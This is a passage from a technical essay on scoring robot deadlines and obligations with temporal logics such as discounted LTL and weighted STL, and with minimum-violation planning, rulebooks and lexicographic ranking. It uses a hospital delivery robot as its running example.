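All of these scores need somebody to set a window. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, object that any set of windows cuts the future into a few zones, when the difference between near and far is gradual. They work in linear temporal logic (LTL), which counts steps instead of clock time, and attach a discounting function η to the operators. If p first becomes true at step i, the discounted formula F p has the value η(i). The function must fall at every step and tend to zero. Examples include λ^i, with λ between 0 and 1, and 1/(i + 1). *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the idea to a logic about the strategies of several agents.

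With one step per minute and λ = 0.98, run A scores 0.60, runs B and C score 0.47, and run D scores 0. With λ = 0.9, the scores are 0.07, 0.02 and 0. Choosing λ = 0.98 means claiming that a dose loses half its value every 34 minutes, while choosing 0.9 means claiming that it does so every six and a half minutes. If someone sets the robot to record every ten seconds but leaves λ at 0.98, they change this claim by accident, and run A's score drops from 0.60 to 0.05.

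Under λ^i, the first minute of waiting lowers the score about twice as much as the thirty-eighth, and the curve has no break at minute 30. A medicine that works equally well at any time in the first half-hour and less well after that needs a score that stays level until minute 30 and then falls. η has to fall at every step, so it can't stay level, and the writer would have to add the ordinary deadline with an "or", as in averaged STL.

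Almagor and colleagues also consider functions that tend to another value, such as ½, for people who are ambivalent rather than pessimistic about the future. An extremely late dose then keeps about half its value, which may be reasonable for a vitamin but is wrong for a seizure drug.

Their main result is an algorithm that checks whether every possible run of a system scores at least some threshold. For exponential discounting, this is no harder in the worst case than the same check in ordinary LTL. But a threshold reintroduces a deadline. With λ = 0.98, the robot has to arrive by minute 34 to score at least 0.5.

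Discounting can also combine "sooner" with "longer". One of Almagor and colleagues' formulas describes a disk-repair procedure that should start soon and run for a long time. Applying the same pattern to "arrive soon, and don't leave soon", with λ = 0.98 for both parts and one reading per minute, gives run A a score of 0.11, run B 0.05 and run C 0.47. The robot that came seven minutes late and stayed ranks well above the one that came on time and left after ten minutes. That order may be right for a patient who needed company, but it is wrong for one who needed the dose by minute 30.

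## Weighted signal temporal logic: preferences about when

Weighted signal temporal logic (wSTL) lets the writer give every moment in a window its own positive weight. Unlike a discounting function, the weights can stay level until a deadline and then fall. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, designed the weights to change a formula's score without changing its verdict. The weights work well for ranking punctual deliveries, but late ones are harder to rank because nothing that happens after the window affects the score.

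### Weights on tasks, alternatives and moments

Like averaged STL, wSTL is meant to reward early completion. Mehdipour and colleagues begin with two signals that satisfy F[0,5] p by the same margin, one at step 1 and the other at step 5, and note that even their average-based score from 2019 rates them equally. Silano, Caballero and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems*, give the same reason for adding wSTL to a planner for drone inspections of wind turbines.

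Weights can go in three places:

- On the parts of an "and", a weight is the importance of that part. The robot has to do all of them.
- On the parts of an "or", a weight is the priority of that alternative. The robot has to do only one.
- On the moments in a window, a weight is the importance of p at that moment for G, and the priority of doing p at that moment for F.

Importance matters most when a robot can't follow all its rules. In one of the paper's examples, a car has to reach a green area within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of that lane. It can either drive through the blocked stretch or change lanes, and each choice breaks one rule for two of the eight readings. The two routes tie if the weights are equal, but changing lanes gets the better score if avoiding the blocked stretch has the larger weight.

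Mehdipour and colleagues also had a simulated robot plan a route that could pass through either of two regions, with priorities of 2 and 1. The robot went through the region with priority 2, and when they swapped the priorities, it went through the other region. The weights in this test applied to places, and the paper gives weights to moments only when scoring example signals.

### The normalised formula

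To calculate a weighted score, we divide each weight by the total of the weights on the same operator. Writing w̄ for the result, we multiply each part's score as follows:

| Where the part is | Multiplier if its score is positive | Multiplier if its score is negative |
|---|---|---|
| in an "and", or at a moment in G | 1 − w̄ | w̄ |
| in an "or", or at a moment in F | w̄ | 1 − w̄ |

Then we take the minimum for "and" and G, and the maximum for "or" and F, as in space robustness. If xᵢ is the score of part i, the rule for "and" in one line is

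min over i of ((½ − w̄ᵢ) · sign(xᵢ) + ½) · xᵢ.

In an "and", the factor 1 − w̄ shrinks a satisfied task's margin more when the task is more important. Because the score is the minimum of the weighted margins, this makes the more important task more likely to set the score, and a planner then works on it first. In the paper's example, one task has weight 4 and another has weight 2, so their w̄ values are 2/3 and 1/3. If a signal satisfies both tasks by 0.25, the more important task sets the score at 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.083. If a signal violates both by 0.25, the same task sets it at −0.25 × 2/3, or −0.167.

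For the deadline F[0,5] p, suppose the weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for steps 0 to 5, which add up to 21. A signal that satisfies p by a margin of 1 at step 1, and has a margin of 0 at every other step, scores 5/21. If the margin of 1 comes at step 5 instead, the signal scores 1/21. Without weights, both signals score 1.

The weighted score always has the same sign as space robustness, so it is sound in the same sense. This soundness theorem holds for any way of combining scores that gives "and" and G the sign of the smallest score, and "or" and F the sign of the largest. Mehdipour and colleagues only sketch the proof, which works up from the predicates. A predicate's score has no weight, and each combining step keeps the same sign as space robustness, so the whole formula's score has that sign too.

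The normalised formula doesn't always meet the theorem's condition. In continuous time, w̄ is the weight at a given moment divided by the integral of the weights over the window, so it can exceed 1. With equal weights on a half-hour window measured in hours, w̄ is 2, so 1 − w̄ is −1 and a missed deadline gets a positive score. Measuring in minutes fixes this, because w̄ is then 1/30. Recordings made at intervals avoid the problem if the window contains at least two readings.

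Mehdipour and colleagues also define a weighted version of their averaging score. When p holds at some point in the window, the score for F is the weighted sum of p's positive values. In their example, three signals all score 0.375 without weights. They then set each step's weight to γ times the previous step's weight, where γ is a fraction. As γ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score of the signal with the earliest positive values rises from 0.42 to 0.945, and the score of the one with the latest falls from 0.33 to 0.005.

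Like other averages, this score depends partly on how long the robot stays. With the weights 6 to 1, a robot that is present only at step 1 scores 5/21. A robot that arrives at step 3 and stays until step 5 scores higher, 3/21 + 2/21 + 1/21 = 6/21, although it arrived two steps later.

### Multiplying by the weight alone

Later papers mostly use a simpler rule. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, multiply each part's score by its weight, whatever its sign, and then take the minimum or maximum. Soundness is easy to prove, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. With all weights equal to 1, the rule gives ordinary space robustness. (Under the normalised formula, equal weights would shrink the score, though the examples in the 2020 paper use the ordinary rules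 for operators without weights.)

The two rules give the same ranking when the robot meets the deadline. The signals that scored 5/21 and 1/21 now score 5 and 1. The rules differ for the parts that the normalised formula multiplies by 1 − w̄, which are the satisfied parts of an "and" and the missed parts of an "or".

Suppose a robot can go to region A, with priority 10, or region B, with priority 1, and its current plan misses both by half a metre. Under the multiplicative rule, A scores −5 and B scores −0.5. B's score is the maximum, so a planner that improves the plan step by step moves it towards B, the lower-priority region. Under the normalised rule, A scores −0.5 × 1/11 and B scores −0.5 × 10/11, so the planner moves the plan towards A. Mehdipour and colleagues intended this behaviour and illustrate it with a similar example.

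Timing weights have the same problem. Robots P and Q both miss F[0,5] p. P comes within a metre of the required area at step 1 and then drives away, while Q approaches steadily and arrives at step 6. Their margins at steps 0 to 5 are below, in metres.

| Robot | Margins at steps 0 to 5 | Normalised score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 | −0.76 | −5 |
| Q | −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 | −0.95 | −1 |

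The normalised formula ranks P higher because P came close at a high-priority moment. That ranking may help a planner, which can still change the route so that the robot arrives early. It makes little sense as a judgement on a finished delivery, since Q was one step late and P never arrived. The multiplicative rule ranks Q higher, but only because it penalises near misses less at low-priority moments. Neither score uses the fact that Q arrived at step 6.

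### Closeness and punctuality in one number

Both rules multiply a margin in metres by a weight for time, so a robot can make up for arriving late by getting closer. Under the half-metre rule for "at the bedside" and the same deadline, F[0,5] p, a robot that stops 40 centimetres from the bed at step 1 has a margin of 0.1, and one that reaches the bed at step 4 has a margin of 0.5. Their normalised scores are 0.1 × 5/21 ≈ 0.024 and 0.5 × 2/21 ≈ 0.048. The later robot scores twice as much, although both were close enough to hand over the dose.

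A writer who cares only about time can count p as 1 when it is true and −1 when it is false. These values need to be finite, because multiplying infinity by a weight does not change it. Karagulle and colleagues (2024) represent yes-or-no conditions as plus or minus infinity, so weights on moments would do nothing in their scheme.

When p is either 1 or −1, every missed F[0,5] p scores −15/21 under the normalised formula and −1 under the multiplicative rule. A robot that arrives at step 6 therefore gets the same score as one that never arrives. The −15/21 depends only on the weights, because the maximum always comes from step 0, which has the largest weight.

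### Widening the window

One way to distinguish late deliveries is to extend the window past the deadline and give the extra minutes smaller weights. For the hospital runs, we compare two formulas, using the multiplicative rule and one reading per minute:

| Run | F[0,30] p, weights fall from 31 to 1 | F[0,60] p, weights stay at 31 until minute 30, then fall to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 31 |
| B and C | −1 | 24 |
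| D | −1 | −1 |

With the longer window, the late deliveries score between the punctual one and the one that never came. The window's weights have the plateau shape described in the discussion of time-value functions, and dividing them by 31 gives 1 for run A and 0.77 for runs B and C. But weights have to be positive, so they can't represent a delivery that is worse than none.

The more serious objection is that runs B and C now satisfy the formula. Both arrived within 60 minutes, so F[0,60] p is true and their score of 24 is positive. A ward that replaced its 30-minute rule with this formula would log a delivery seven minutes late as a success. The deadline with an extension in averaged STL has the same drawback.

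### Keeping the original deadline

The obvious repair is to join the strict deadline to the extended one with "and":

F[0,30] p and F[0,60] p, with weights on the moments of the second part.

Every run that meets the strict deadline also meets the extended one, so the verdict is the same as for F[0,30] p alone. The score for late runs is also the same. In run B, the strict part scores −1 and the extended part scores 24, so the minimum is −1. Run D, in which the delivery never came, also scores −1. Giving the extended part a weight of 10 lowers run D to −10, which separates it from a late delivery. But a robot that is one minute late and a robot that is 30 minutes late still both score −1, because the minimum masks the positive score of the extended part.

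*Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026) defines a language with both strict and soft operators. Each window starts when an event occurs, so the clock for a dose can start with the patient's request. But a soft deadline has the same verdict as a strict one and only one weight for the whole window. With a weight of 3, run A scores 3 and runs B, C and D score −3. The weight can show that a dose matters more than a blanket, but not that minute 37 is better than minute 59.

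The simplest fix is to report both the verdict on F[0,30] p and the weighted score of F[0,60] p. Run A gets "true" and 31, runs B and C get "false" and 24, and run D gets "false" and −1. These two results are enough for a monitor, but a planner also needs a rule for trading one against the other, or it can use a strict ranking instead of weights.

We can get everything into one score by adding logically redundant deadlines. We join F[0,30] p, F[0,31] p and so on up to F[0,60] p with "and", and give them weights of 1, 2 and so on up to 31. A robot that meets the first deadline meets all the others, so the verdict is the same as for F[0,30] p alone. When the robot is late, each deadline it misses scores the negative of its weight, and the minimum is the score of the last one it missed. In run B, the last missed deadline is at minute 36 and has a weight of 7.

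| Run | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | 1 |
| B and C | false | −7 |
| D | false | −31 |

The score of a late delivery is now exactly the negative of its tardiness, up to 30 minutes late. The normalised formula gives the same order, with −7/496 for runs B and C and −31/496 for run D. The writer can also distinguish punctual deliveries by putting falling weights between 0 and 1 on the moments of F[0,30] p. If these fall from 1 to 1/31, run A scores 6/31 and a robot that arrives at minute 5 scores 26/31. (A robot that is one minute late then scores −1/31 instead of −1, which doesn't affect the order.)

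This construction shows that wSTL can score delays by their length while still counting each one as a violation, but the 31 weights amount to a table of losses, one for each minute of delay. An engineer who already has that table could apply it directly to the tardiness. Writing it as a formula is useful mainly when the planner accepts only formulas, and the 30 extra deadlines make the planning problem larger.

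The construction also fails if p measures distance. Suppose again that the robot in run B covers its last 40 metres at a steady speed between minutes 30 and 37. Its worst weighted score is about −89, from the deadline at minute 33, when it is still about 23 metres away. The robot in run D, which stops one metre from the bed and never delivers, scores −0.5 × 31, or −15.5. So again, the robot that never delivers scores higher than the one that is seven minutes late.

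### Which rankings weights can produce

The redundant deadlines leave the verdict unchanged but allow rankings that no weights on F[0,30] p could produce. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this effect in general in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, using the multiplicative rule. They call a formula rank-realizable over a set of signals if, for every ordering of the set, some choice of weights produces that ordering. The formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest such set.

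Their first example has two conditions joined by "and", and four signals that satisfy both. The margins are 8 and 1/8 for the first signal, 2 and 1/2 for the second, 1/2 and 2 for the third, and 1/8 and 8 for the fourth. The four signals can be ranked in 24 orders, but different weights produce only seven of them. For example, no weights can put the first and fourth signals in the top two places. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 orders possible, because the copies can have different weights. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't add any orders.

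In other cases, copying can help with either connective. For one formula that requires "x or y" at every step from 0 to 3, either kind of copy raised the largest set they could confirm from 6 signals to 12. They conclude that a formula's structure matters as well as the number of its weights, and that it is still unclear when a copy helps.

They also tested a more realistic task, in which a robot visits one of two regions within 10 seconds, reaches a third in the next 10, and avoids an unsafe area throughout. The formula did not pass their test for twelve simulated paths. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so every order of the paths might still be possible. Several of the paths were nearly identical, which makes it hard to rank them in every order. For the best possible set of signals, the same formula can rank at least 45 of them in every possible order, and 45 was the largest number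 they could test within an hour. But those signals don't have to be paths that a real robot could drive, so this result doesn't guarantee much about any particular robot.

Two limits hold whatever the formula's capacity. First, as Karagulle and colleagues (2026) point out, soundness means that every signal with a positive score ranks above every signal with a negative score, and all signals that score zero tie. If three runs meet a deadline and two miss it, weights can produce at most 3! × 2!, or 12, of the 120 possible orders. Second, weights apply only to times within the window, so no weights on F[0,30] p can separate runs B, C and D when p is a yes-or-no condition.

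Even among punctual runs, timing weights can't always express a preference for a later arrival. If each robot is at the bedside for only one minute, the score is that minute's weight, so the writer can rank the arrival times in any order. But if robots stay until the end of the window, the score is the largest weight from the arrival onward, so an earlier robot never scores lower than a later one. A nurse who prefers minute 20 to minute 5 would then have to change the formula rather than the weights.

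### Learning weights from people's comparisons

Few nurses could write down 31 weights, but most could say which of two deliveries they prefer. Karagulle and colleagues (2024) use such comparisons to find the weights. They search for weights that score the preferred signal higher in every pair, or in as many pairs as possible if no weights work for all of them. Scaling every outermost weight by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so they can restrict the search to weights between 0 and 1.

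They tested this with eight participants, aged 25 to 35, in each of two simulated driving scenarios. A car approached a stop sign in one and a pedestrian on a crossing in the other. Each participant compared 50 pairs of drives, all of which followed the traffic rule. The researchers used 35 pairs to find the weights and the other 15 to test them, and repeated this with ten random splits. The table shows the average accuracy on the test pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

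| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets of wSTL weights | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| wSTL weights improved by gradient descent | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry model (a standard model of pairwise choices) | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The random search did about as well as the standard methods on the stop sign and slightly better at the crossing. With eight people, this is weak evidence that wSTL predicts preferences better, but it shows that a formula with learned weights can predict them about as well as methods that aren't constrained by a formula.

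The advantage of wSTL is safety. In another test, on one participant's data from the stop-sign scenario, each pair contained one drive that followed the rule and one that broke it. After training only on rule-following drives, wSTL chose the rule-following drive every time, the Bradley–Terry model 40% of the time, and the support vector machine 31%. Soundness guarantees wSTL's 100%, so the test is mainly useful for evaluating the other two methods. When their training data included rule-breaking drives, the Bradley–Terry model improved to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%, but neither has any guarantee for new cases.

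All the methods were also less accurate on new pairs when a participant gave less consistent answers to the stop-sign questions, which the researchers asked twice. They add that even 50 comparisons could overwhelm participants.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaces the random search with mixed-integer linear programming. Weights on nested operators multiply one another, so the method takes logarithms to turn the products into sums that a linear solver can handle. Because logarithms exist only for positive numbers, it first removes every part of the formula whose score has the opposite sign to the whole formula's, since such a part can't affect the result. If the remaining scores are negative, it uses their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

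Their first experiment uses the same kind of navigation task as the 2026 paper. They generated ten paths with random weights, grouped them into five pairs and made three sets of preferences: an original set, one with a single answer reversed and one with all five reversed. Each set led to a visibly different path, so the method responds to the answers, but the answers did not come from recruited participants.

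In the second experiment, the researchers learned weights from the results of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 Formula 1 races at Monza and used them to rank the cars in the 2025 race. Accuracy is the share of pairs of cars ranked in the right order. The random search used the best of 10,000 sets of weights, and its figures are averages over 1,000 repeats.

| Cars included | Method | Accuracy on training races | Accuracy on the 2025 race |
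|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random search | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Mixed-integer programming | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random search | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | Mixed-integer programming | 85.3% | 85.3% |

For finishers, the better fit to past races did not carry over to the new one. With all cars included, the solver was more accurate than the random search on the new race, but the random search's accuracy on that race had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, and there was only one test race. Without lap times in the formula, the solver's accuracy with all cars was 90.2% on the training races but 64.7% on the new one, which the researchers describe as overfitting.

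They also read the learned weights as a guide to what matters in a race, but the ranking depended on which cars were in the data. Starting position came first and lap times second with finishers only, while lap times came first and starting position third with all cars. A larger weight also doesn't always mean greater importance. Under the multiplicative rule, when a signal satisfies an "and", giving one part a larger weight makes that part less likely to set the score.

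None of these preferences was about a missed deadline. The two traffic rules in the 2024 study have no time limit, so participants could express a preference for an earlier stop only by choosing between whole drives, and those choices also reflected any preferences about speed or position. The navigation task has deadlines, but its preferences came from constructed pairs. The Formula 1 data involve time because they rank cars by finishing order, but that ranking doesn't measure how much anyone minded a delay. The 2026 study used no human judgements.

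To learn timing weights, a ward would need nurses to compare deliveries with different arrival times, including late ones. If every delivery in the examples were on time, the data would provide no information about the weights after minute 30. A nurse might also prefer a robot that stopped for a fallen patient and arrived two minutes late to one that drove past the patient and arrived on time. No weights on the 30-minute rule could reproduce that preference, so the method would rank the pair in the wrong order.

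## Choosing which obligation will be late

When a robot can't meet every deadline, it can use violation scores to choose which one to miss. Suppose one patient is waiting for a dose and another for a meal, and the robot has two possible plans:

- Option X: the dose arrives 4 minutes late and the meal arrives on time.
- Option Y: the dose arrives on time and the meal arrives 20 minutes late.

One method is to choose the option with the lowest total weighted tardiness. If each minute of delay has a weight of 3 for the dose and 1 for the meal, the total is 3 × 4 = 12 for X and 1 × 20 = 20 for Y, so the robot chooses X. If the dose's weight is above 5, the total for X exceeds 20 and the robot chooses Y.

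The other method is a strict ranking. If the dose ranks first, the robot compares the two dose delays and considers the meal delays only if the dose delays are equal. Engineers call this a lexicographic ranking because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The robot now chooses Y, and would even if the meal came five hours late.

Most planners that use these methods are for self-driving cars, where a typical conflict is between staying in lane and passing a parked vehicle.

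### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks a robot's rules as little as possible when no plan can keep them all. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each rule a fixed reward, which a plan earns only if it satisfies the rule. Their program finds the plan with the largest total reward.

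With rewards of 3 for a punctual dose and 1 for a punctual meal, X earns 1 and Y earns 3, so the robot chooses Y. The weighted sum, with the same ratio, led it to choose X. The choice changes because the rewards don't depend on how late the dose or meal is. Once the robot has missed a deadline, further delay doesn't reduce its reward, so it has no reason to hurry.

Whoever specifies the mission sets the rewards. Tůmová and colleagues mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger. A sum of rewards guarantees this kind of priority only if the top reward is larger than all the lower ones combined. Delivering four meals on time would earn 4, more than the dose would, so this robot would miss the dose to deliver them.

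*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) measures a violation partly by how long it lasts. Its "level of unsafety" is the shortest total time that must be cut from a run for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's priority number. If a car spends eight seconds in the wrong lane to pass a parked van, the time to cut is eight seconds.

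Suppose the rule is that the dose must never be overdue. In option X the dose is overdue for four minutes, and those are the minutes to cut. The level of unsafety is therefore the same as weighted tardiness, and each extra minute overdue adds the priority number to it.

The designer also sorts the rules into classes. The program adds up the unsafety within each class and compares the totals lexicographically, starting with the highest class. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also uses this ordering. The robot's choice in our example therefore depends on how the designer sorts the rules. If the dose and the meal are in one class, with priority numbers 3 and 1, X totals 12 and Y totals 20, so the robot chooses X. If the dose is in a higher class than the meal, X scores (12, 0) and Y scores (0, 20), so the robot chooses Y.

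Reyes Castro and colleagues consider only plans that reach the destination. From those, they select the plans with the least unsafety, and then the fastest of these. A robot therefore can't avoid a violation by abandoning the trip, whereas the planner that minimises temporal relaxation can drop a task.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more flexible system, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is any function that gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority. Some pairs of rules may be unranked.

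One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. For the dose and the meal, the result depends on how the rulebook orders the two rules:

| Order of the two rules | Robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Dose above meal | Y |
| Meal above dose | X |
| No ranking between them, or equal rank | no preference |
| Equal rank, merged into one rule with weights 3 and 1 | X (12 against 20) |
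| Equal rank, merged into one rule with weights 6 and 1 | Y (24 against 20) |

Ranking the rules equally doesn't determine which plan to choose, because each plan is worse on one rule and no higher rule decides between them. The designer has to merge the rules, and may use a weighted sum. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares plans by their largest violation within a class. If we measure violations in minutes, X's largest is 4 and Y's is 20, so the robot chooses X.

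How much worse a violation gets with another minute depends on how the designer scores the rule. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the score is 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then once the car has had to speed for a moment, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A ward could likewise score a dose by its tardiness, or by a curve that a doctor has drawn.

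They argue that national and global regulations should set the most important priorities, especially those for safety and liability, after an informed public debate, leaving manufacturers to set the rest. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ordered groups. They say the order is open for discussion, except for human safety at the top.

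In one of their experiments, two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because it has more room to brake there and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If avoiding collisions where the car is at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. This ranking puts responsibility for a crash ahead of its severity, which is a debatable moral judgement.

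### Strict ranking with STL scores

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* applies a strict ranking to STL scores. Comparing the scores exactly is a problem because it ranks violations of 3.005 and 100 ahead of violations of 3.006 and 2. If these were minutes of delay to a dose and a meal, the robot would bring the meal 98 minutes later to bring the dose 0.06 seconds sooner.

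The planner therefore rounds the violations before it compares them:

1. It computes each rule's robustness. A negative score becomes a violation of the same size, and any other score becomes zero.
2. It sorts each violation into a numbered interval. Interval 0 contains only zero, and higher numbers stand for larger violations.
3. It writes the interval numbers in binary, side by side, with the most important rule first, and reads them as one whole number.
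4. It searches for the plan with the smallest number. The search tries random control inputs, shifts towards those that score well and gradually narrows its range.

Suppose the intervals are five minutes wide, with 0 for no delay, 1 to 6 for delays of up to 30 minutes, and 7 for anything longer. Each number takes three binary digits. Option X gives 001 for the dose and 000 for the meal, which together make 001000, or 8. Option Y gives 000100, or 4, so the robot chooses Y because it has the lower number. The meal can add at most 7, so the robot would choose Y however late the meal was.

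Delaying the dose by another minute usually adds nothing to the total. Doses one minute late and four minutes late, for example, are both in interval 1. If one plan brings the dose one minute late and the meal 20 minutes late, and another brings the dose four minutes late and the meal on time, their totals are 12 and 8, so the robot chooses the plan with the later dose. But delaying the dose from five minutes late to six adds 8, which is more than any delay to the meal can add. The first second of lateness also adds 8, because only an on-time dose is in interval 0.

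The researchers tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ranked rules. The conventional method optimises the top rule, then the second without making the first worse, and so on. It took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new planner, and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. Where it found one, the two methods gave nearly identical results. Some of the failures may have occurred because the researchers ran the conventional method with the same random search and discarded every sample that did worse on a higher rule.

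The designers ordered the 12 rules and put keeping to the schedule last, below limits on acceleration. That order may suit a taxi passenger, but a hospital couldn't use it. The schedule rule also measures lateness as the car's distance from its scheduled position at the end of a three-second plan, rather than in minutes.

Scores that measure only time did poorly in one scenario where the car had to make way for an ambulance. When the planner used combined time robustness, the car drove off the road and never returned to its lane. The researchers prefer a score that adds a distance to a length of time, with a weight that the user sets. The planner therefore still needs a weight within each rule, although it needs none between rules.

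### Norms that a robot can suspend

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use weights to settle conflicts between a robot's norms, which include moral and social rules as well as its duties. Each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a weight. At every time step the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one at step t costs

weight × 0.99^t.

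While a norm is suspended, the automaton that tracks it stays in the same state, as if the step had not happened. The robot can then go back to keeping the norm. It looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total cost.

In tests on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, the weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting anyone get hurt. In one test, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would dry in three steps. The penalty was 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waited. In another test, there was broken glass on the floor, and a person had a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass there for one step was at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage.

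For a deadline, the method counts the steps by which the robot is late. Suppose the norm is F[0,30] p, with one step per minute, and the dose arrives at minute 34. The robot can suspend the norm for the four steps from minute 30 to minute 33. The automaton's clock stops during those steps, so the dose counts as just in time. The penalty is the tardiness times the weight, except that each minute adds 1% less than the one before.

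If the dose and the meal are due at the same time, with weights of 3 and 1, X has a penalty of 11.82 and Y has a penalty of 18.21, counting from the deadline. The robot chooses X, as it did with the plain weighted sum. But if the meal is due an hour after the dose, discounting lowers Y's penalty to 9.96 and the robot chooses Y, even though the patients' delays are the same in both cases.

Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They discount future violations so that the total penalty stays finite when a violation never ends, but this also keeps the penalty for suspending a norm forever fairly low, at only 100 times the norm's weight. In a further test with broken glass, the robot could warn the person, who might be on the phone. It chose to interrupt the call and then leave the glass on the floor for good, for a penalty of 103.96, because the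 penalty for cleaning it up would have been 200.

The cap also makes the highest weight work almost like a ranking. An immediate, certain injury carries a penalty of 40,000, while breaking the other three norms forever carries at most 100 × 206 = 20,600. But the same injury 70 steps ahead carries a penalty of about 19,800, so the other three norms together can outweigh it.

The designer has to fix the weights in advance. In the theoretical part of the paper, a ranking comes first, and weights settle conflicts only between norms of equal rank. The program uses only weights, and Kasenberg and Scheutz leave lexicographic ordering to future work.

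### The case for weights

A robot that ranks its obligations strictly can make one unreasonably late to avoid a slight delay to another. If it must either give a dose one minute late or bring a meal three hours late, a robot that ranks doses first will delay the meal. A robot that weights each minute of delay could bring the meal on time and give the dose a minute late, even if a minute's delay to the dose counted 100 times as much as a minute's delay to the meal. I think most nurses would do the same unless the medicine was very urgent.

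A defender of ranking can answer this by tolerating small violations. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) subtracts a threshold from each rule's violation and counts any violation below the threshold as zero. This stops the robot from over-optimising the top rules when it could do better on lower ones. With a threshold of five minutes for the dose, X's four-minute delay counts as zero, so the choice depends on the meal and the robot chooses X.

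The method also covers plans whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose a route has an 80% chance of delivering a dose on time and a 20% chance of delivering it 20 minutes late. The expected delay is 4 minutes, which is below the threshold, but the worst case exceeds the threshold by 15 minutes. The designer can choose a different measure of risk for each rule, and would probably want a more cautious one for doses than for meals.

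It matters how the robot applies the tolerance. It might seem simpler to ignore any difference of less than five minutes between two dose times, but that can send the robot in circles:

| Plan | Dose | Meal |
|---|---|---|
| P | on time | 40 minutes late |
| Q | 4 minutes late | 20 minutes late |
| R | 8 minutes late | on time |

Q beats P and R beats Q, because in each pair the dose times are close and the comparison depends on the meal. But P beats R, because their doses are eight minutes apart, so the preferences form a cycle. A fixed threshold avoids this by scoring each plan separately before comparing them, and Wongpiromsarn proves that risk-aware rulebooks never produce such a cycle. With a five-minute threshold, the robot chooses Q.

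The tolerance only partly answers the objection. A dose six minutes late is now one minute over the threshold, and avoiding that minute still takes priority over avoiding any delay to the meal, however long. The absurd sacrifices now begin only once a dose passes the threshold, and someone has had to decide how much delay to a dose is acceptable for the sake of a meal.

### The case for ranking

Some people think that no number of late meals could justify a late dose. Weights can't express this if the number of meals is unlimited. Suppose each minute of lateness counts 1 for a meal and 3 for a dose. A dose four minutes late then counts 12, and thirteen meals that are each one minute late count 13. The robot would therefore delay one patient's medicine by four minutes to spare thirteen others a one-minute wait for their meals. With a weight of 100 for the dose, it would do the same for 401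 meals.

A real ward has a limited number of meals, though. If there are at most 30, and none can be more than two hours late, their total delay can't exceed 3,600 minutes. If the robot counts whole minutes, any weight above 3,600 then puts the dose first every time. The STL planner's binary digits do the same job, since they give the dose's interval number a weight of 8 when the meal's can't exceed 7. So the choice between weights and ranking is partly a choice about how large the weights should be. (Whether a late dose and a late meal belong on a common scale at all is a separate question.)

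Ranking still has practical advantages. If the ward took on more patients, a weight of 3,601 would have to change, but the ranking "doses before meals" would not. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* similarly argues that good weights vary with the situation and are easy to misinterpret. A ranking is also easier to explain to a patient. Wongpiromsarn proves that any plan that does better than the chosen one on one rule does worse on another rule of no lower priority. A hospital could use this result to record which rule decided each choice.

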